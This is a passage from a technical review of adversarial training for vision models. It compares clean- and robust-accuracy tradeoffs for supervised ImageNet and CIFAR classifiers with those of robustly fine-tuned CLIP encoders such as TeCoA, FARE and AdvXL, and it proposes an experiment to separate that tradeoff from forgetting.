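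Swin is a transformer that processes an image in local windows, and MeanSparse is a modification applied after training. Only the last row has a closely matched non-robust counterpart, from the experiments of Singh and colleagues. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a slightly higher robust accuracy than AdvXL, 71.54% under AutoAttack, presumably at the same budget.

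Robust accuracies for supervised models are more dependable than many of those for CLIP. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists results for four robust ImageNet classifiers on the same 1,000 images. Switching from 100-step PGD to AutoAttack lowered the classifiers' accuracy by only 1.6 to 4.3 points. For the CLIP-based TGA-ZSR, the two published robust accuracies differ by 11 points.

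One of the four, a ViT-B/16, has 74.7% clean and 49.7% robust accuracy. TeCoA-4 has nearly the same clean accuracy on ImageNet but only 42.5% robust accuracy, though its ViT-L/14 has more than three times as many parameters. The supervised network was trained on attacked images for 300 epochs, and TeCoA-4 for two. Brief fine-tuning therefore leaves CLIP encoders well below the best tradeoff between clean and robust accuracy, even on the dataset used to make them robust.

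### CIFAR-10 and the limits of scaling

Work on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 usually allows perturbations of up to 8/255, twice the limit used for ImageNet. Where Bunzel could match the architecture exactly, the mean accuracy loss was 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 on CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many categories as CIFAR-10 and a tenth as many training images per category, so supervised classifiers also lose more accuracy when categories are harder to distinguish and have fewer examples. Some of CLIP's large losses on cars and flowers could have the same cause.

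In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) fitted formulas that predict robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from model size, the amount of training data and the quality of synthetic images. RobustBench lists their best network, trained with 300 million synthetic images, at 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255. The formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some attacks of this size change the small images so much that the original label no longer fits.

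That ceiling applies to robust accuracy, not to the clean-accuracy loss. The robust network's clean accuracy is 2.3 points below a smaller non-robust network's (96.0%) and 5.8 points below the best non-robust result in Bunzel's comparison (99.5%). The smaller network was trained without synthetic images, so the 2.3-point gap probably understates the loss.

### How AdvXL uses web images

A supervised classifier learns a list of weights w_k for each category and picks the category with the highest score. Web images have captions instead of category labels, so AdvXL replaces the learned weights with caption embeddings. For an attacked image x + δ and an image encoder g, the scores are

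$$\text{supervised: } w_k\cdot g(x+\delta), \qquad \text{AdvXL: } \frac{h_j\cdot g(x+\delta)}{\tau\,\|g(x+\delta)\|}$$

where h_j is the embedding of caption j, scaled to length 1, and τ is a learned temperature. A frozen text encoder from CLIPA supplies the embeddings, and the training loss is CLIP's contrastive loss.

This first stage uses small images and one or two attack steps. A much shorter second stage trains on attacked ImageNet images at full size, usually with three steps. In a test with a ViT-B/16, strengthening the second-stage attack from one step to three, with the same attack budget, raised robust accuracy from 50.6% to 52.5% but lowered clean accuracy from 75.0% to 73.0%.

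Increasing the scale, by contrast, raised both accuracies. The table shows computation relative to the first row and robust accuracy under 20-step PGD.

| Network | Images besides ImageNet | Computation | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | None | 1 | 73.4% | 53.0% |
| ViT-L/16 | None | 3 | 75.0% | 55.0% |
| ViT-H/14 | None | 11 | 76.7% | 54.8% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K, same number of samples | 3 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
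| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21K | 13 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M | 18 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B | 53 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

When trained on ImageNet alone, ViT-H/14 was no more robust than the smaller ViT-L/16. It did better than ViT-L/16 when both were trained on ImageNet-21K, a collection of about 13 million labelled images. Using ImageNet-21K raised ViT-L/16's clean and robust accuracy by about 1 point each without processing more samples, so more varied data helps even without longer training. Moving from ImageNet alone to DataComp-1B raised ViT-H/14's clean accuracy by 6.6 points and its robust accuracy by 13.4 points, although training also processed many more samples.

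These gains do not show that the clean-accuracy loss shrank, because non-robust models also improve with scale. Wang and colleagues did not train a matching model without attacks. The 336-pixel ViT-L/14 that Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned on clean ImageNet images provides a rough lower bound on the loss. It has less than a third as many parameters as AdvXL's ViT-g/14 but reached about 86%, 2 points more. The best non-robust result in Bunzel's comparison, 91.0% for a version of CoCa, is 7 points above AdvXL. AdvXL probably lost between 2 and 7 points, which is no clear improvement on the losses of much smaller supervised networks.

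### Tasks inside and outside robust training

After robust training on ImageNet, testing on ImageNet measures accuracy only on the categories where the training loss helps preserve it, so damage to zero-shot generalisation shows up only on other tasks.

A supervised classifier has no direct equivalent of a zero-shot test, because it has no weights w_k for a flower species it was never trained on. Those weights have to be learned from labelled flowers, which can recover part of the lost accuracy by giving more weight to the useful features that remain. CLIP computes its weights from the category names, and the text encoder usually stays frozen, so the weights don't adjust when the image embeddings change.

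The table puts both kinds of loss side by side. Negative losses are gains.

| Robust model | Non-robust reference | Training budget | Loss on the source dataset | Loss on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four larger ImageNet classifiers | Same architectures and images | 4/255 | 7.8 points | No zero-shot test |
| 41 CIFAR-10 classifiers | Same architectures | 8/255 | 7.9 points | No zero-shot test |
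| FARE-2 | CLIP before fine-tuning | 2/255 | 0.7 points | 6.1 points |
| TeCoA-2 | CLIP before fine-tuning | 2/255 | −5.3 points | 13.1 points |
| FARE-4 | CLIP before fine-tuning | 4/255 | 4.5 points | 12.0 points |
| TeCoA-4 | CLIP before fine-tuning | 4/255 | −0.3 points | 18.9 points |
| ΔCLIP | CLIPA-v2 ViT-H/14 | Up to 8/255 | No classification task | 7.0 points (ImageNet) |

TeCoA trained on ImageNet's labels and the original CLIP did not, so TeCoA's gains over CLIP on ImageNet do not show that robustness left accuracy intact. When Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned their ViT-L/14 on clean ImageNet images, its accuracy rose by 9.6 points. TeCoA-4's gain was about 9 points smaller than that, and TeCoA-2's was about 4 points smaller. The 9-point difference is close to what supervised classifiers lose at 4/255, although the clean fine-tuning used larger images than TeCoA and ran for ten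 epochs instead of two.

### Transfer learning as the nearest equivalent

Transfer learning adapts a trained network to a new task with new labels. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* that robust ImageNet classifiers often did better on new tasks than non-robust ones, despite their lower accuracy on ImageNet. Robust training therefore does not have to make a network's features less useful for other tasks.

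That result does not directly apply to CLIP. The non-robust classifiers in the comparison were also trained only on ImageNet, whereas CLIP starts with much broader knowledge that it can lose. Training on the new labels also let each classifier use whichever of its features were helpful.

Singh and colleagues adapted a robust ConvNeXt-B to three other datasets by training it on images attacked at 8/255. It reached 84.0% clean accuracy on Flowers, 93.6% on CIFAR-10 and 74.8% on CIFAR-100. TeCoA-4, trained at 4/255, scored 38.4% on Flowers, but it had to recognise the species from their names alone. The ConvNeXt figures don't show how much accuracy was lost to robustness, because there is no non-robust network adapted in the same way to compare them with.

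Multimodal systems allow another indirect test because a language model can learn to use features from any image encoder. In one comparison on clean images, *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* reports that a system scored 75.5 with CLIP's encoder, 67.1 with FARE-4 and 57.9 with an adversarially trained ViT-B/16. The ViT-B/16 is smaller than FARE-4's ViT-L/14, so its low score could be due to its size as well as its narrower training.

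Reznik and colleagues tested robust classifiers on unusual pictures of familiar categories. They used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures on which two robust classifiers confidently disagreed, then asked people to choose between the two categories. Another 17 robust classifiers, which had no part in making the pictures, agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The results show that classifiers can have good clean and robust accuracy on ImageNet yet generalise poorly within its categories. They do not show that adversarial training caused the mismatch with people, because the averages cover only robust classifiers.

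### The ordinary tradeoff and forgetting

The loss in fine-tuned CLIP models most likely comes from both forgetting and the ordinary tradeoff between accuracy and robustness. The best evidence for the tradeoff is ΔCLIP, because robust training probably lowered its ImageNet accuracy by 2 to 5 points even though it had nothing to forget. Singh and colleagues' pairs of supervised models also support the tradeoff explanation, since the training data did not become narrower when adversarial training began.

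The controls fine-tuned on clean images provide the most direct evidence about forgetting. With a ViT-B/32, they lost about half as much zero-shot accuracy as TeCoA when fine-tuned on TinyImageNet, but only a sixth as much when fine-tuned on ImageNet.

The remaining loss is not necessarily the ordinary tradeoff between robustness and accuracy. Training against attacks forces larger changes to the encoder, and a narrow training set does not limit how those changes affect other kinds of image. FARE's results suggest that this happens. Ordinary forgetting cannot explain its losses, yet even with EuroSAT excluded, FARE-4 lost a mean of 9.1 points on the other datasets, twice its loss on ImageNet.

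The other datasets may be harder to classify robustly, just as CIFAR-100 is harder than CIFAR-10. Replacing ImageNet with three million web images also barely improved FARE's clean accuracy. This suggests that narrow training data is not the main cause, although three million images may still be too few.

An experiment with a supervised classifier could separate these effects. It would start from a network trained on all 1,000 ImageNet categories and freeze the final layer, much as CLIP's text encoder stays frozen. Four copies would then train further for the same number of steps, on clean or attacked images from either 500 categories or all 1,000. If A is the clean accuracy on the 500 categories left out of the narrow runs, then

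$$\text{tradeoff} = A_{\text{clean},1000} - A_{\text{attacked},1000}, \qquad \text{forgetting} = A_{\text{clean},1000} - A_{\text{clean},500}$$

and any further drop in the copy trained on attacked images from 500 categories comes from the combination of attacks and narrow data. The same design would work for CLIP, with ImageNet as the narrow data and a web-scale collection as the broad data.
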